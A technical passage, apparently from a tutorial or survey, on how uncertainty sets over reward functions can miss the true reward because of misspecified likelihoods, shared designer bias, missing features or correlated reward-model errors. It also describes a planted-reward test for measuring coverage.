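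The reported experiments used a simpler rule with no base value, in which the budget was 10 times the KL divergence. The researchers tried multipliers of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and chose the largest. They tuned the multiplier using scores from a stronger, held-out reward model, so the budget depends on how well training performed according to that model. Errors that both reward models share would not affect the budget.

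### Why a nominal 95% can be wrong

A probability level is only as good as the model behind it, and more evidence can make a bad model's coverage worse. Let Q be the true distribution of one piece of evidence, such as an answer to a question, and let P_w be the distribution that the planner's likelihood predicts under weights w. After n independent pieces, the logarithm of the posterior odds of w over w′ is approximately

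n · ( KL(Q‖P_w′) − KL(Q‖P_w) ),

plus a constant from the prior. The posterior therefore concentrates on the weights whose predictions are closest to Q. If the likelihood is right, these are the true weights, provided that the evidence can distinguish them from the others. If it is wrong, they may be different weights, and the posterior still narrows around them as n grows.

With an overconfident likelihood, collecting more data can make the set less likely to contain the true reward. Suppose the true lava weight is −8 and people say whether they would cross one lava cell to save four steps. Their answers are noisy, with a confidence parameter β of 0.5, so about 12% say yes. The planner assumes β = 1, so it would infer a weight of −6 from that 12%. With a flat prior, its 95% interval contains the true weight in about 57% of surveys of 20 people, but in fewer than 2% of surveys of 100. With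 100 answers, the lowest weight in the interval is typically about −6.7. A robot using that weight would cross one lava cell to save seven steps, although the detour is better under the true weight.

The estimator can be wrong even when people's errors are balanced. Lin and colleagues describe people who can meet a requirement with one unit of one input or 100 units of another. Both inputs cost the same per unit, so the first option is far better. People misjudge the relative costs at random, and fewer than 1 in 150 choose the second option. A popular method of inverse optimization finds the costs that make all the observed choices as close to optimal as possible. As the number of observations grows, its estimate converges to costs that make the two options equally good, because every observed choice is then optimal. A planner that relies on this estimate picks between the two at random and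 pays about 36 on average, when it could have paid 0.7. In this example, adding an uncertainty set around the same wrong estimate makes the planner choose the better option.

Systematic errors by designers are harder to correct. If every designer tends to penalize rare damage half as much as they should, collecting more of their rewards gives a more precise estimate of the wrong weight. The term σ in Lin and colleagues' bound represents this shared bias, and estimating its size requires information from outside the decisions.

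Raising the coverage level doesn't help if the true reward depends on a feature that the planner doesn't have. Suppose heat does the damage, and the long route passes three hot cells next to the lava, each of which subtracts 2 points. The long route's true return is then −14, but a set of lava weights still gives it exactly −8, whether the set's nominal coverage is 90% or 99.9%. The linear method of Liu, Sun and Zheng similarly lost its guarantee when the true reward included features missing from training.

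Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models in an ensemble can all be wrong together, even when they come from different pretraining runs. If five reward models have independent errors that are as likely to be positive as negative, the chance that all five overrate a given response is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If their errors are instead normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the chance is 1 in 6, and it would take 31 models to bring it back to 3%.

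Using different architectures may not give the set enough coverage. Wang and colleagues built an ensemble for their comparison from five small networks with different architectures, all trained on the same labelled pairs. Policies trained with this ensemble did worse than policies from standard training with a single reward model. The single model was larger than the ensemble's members, so weaker members may explain part of the gap.

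### A test with planted rewards

A designer can measure coverage directly by inventing the true reward and checking whether the method finds it:

1. Write down a true reward, and simulate the evidence that a designer or respondent with that reward would supply.
2. Run the whole method on this evidence, with the same prior, number of samples and settings as in real use.
3. Record whether the set contains the planted reward, and whether the chosen plan's true return is at least its worst-case value.
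4. Repeat with many planted rewards and fresh random draws.

The check on returns matters more, because the worst-case return over a set can be a valid lower bound on the chosen plan's true return even when the set doesn't contain the true reward. With 200 runs, an estimated coverage near 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If none of the 200 runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence.

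If the planted rewards come from the planner's own prior and the evidence from its own likelihood, a correct 95% credible region will contain the planted reward in 95% of runs. This test finds programming mistakes and poor sampling, but it can't show that the planner's assumptions are wrong. The planted cases therefore need to violate those assumptions. Simulated people can be noisier than the likelihood implies or share a bias, and some true rewards can use a feature that the planner lacks.

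The prior's tail needs the same treatment. Suppose the planner guards against all but the worst 5% of lava weights under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so its set contains every weight down to −3.29. The table shows what happens when the planted weights come from other distributions and the evidence contains no information about lava.

| Planted lava weights | Coverage | Average weight when the set misses |
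|---|---|---|
| Normal, as the planner assumes | 95% | −4.1 |
| Uniform, same mean and standard deviation | 97% | −3.4 |
| Power law, same mean and standard deviation | 97% | −5.3 |
| Normal, standard deviation 4 | 79% | −5.5 |
| Normal, mean −2 | 74% | −4.5 |

The power-law weights give higher coverage than the planner's stated level, but when the return does fall below the guarantee, the shortfall is larger. A test that only counts failures would not detect this effect of the heavy tail, so the designer should also record the size of each shortfall.

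The last check is to find which candidate reward determines the plan. A max-min program identifies the rewards under which the plan has its worst return, and the designer can delete one of them and plan again. In Traffic, the worst linear reward for the general max-min policy of Liu, Sun and Zheng gave headway a weight of 0.96 and speed 0.01, so a designer reviewing that policy would ask about headway first. If the reward that determines the plan comes from the tail of a convenient prior or from a guessed outer bound, the plan depends more on that choice than on evidence.

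With 30 posterior samples in the route example, the robot takes the long route in about half of the runs. In 70% of those runs, exactly one sample has a lava weight below −4, and deleting that sample makes the robot cross the lava instead. The designer can then ask somebody who knows the terrain whether that weight is plausible.
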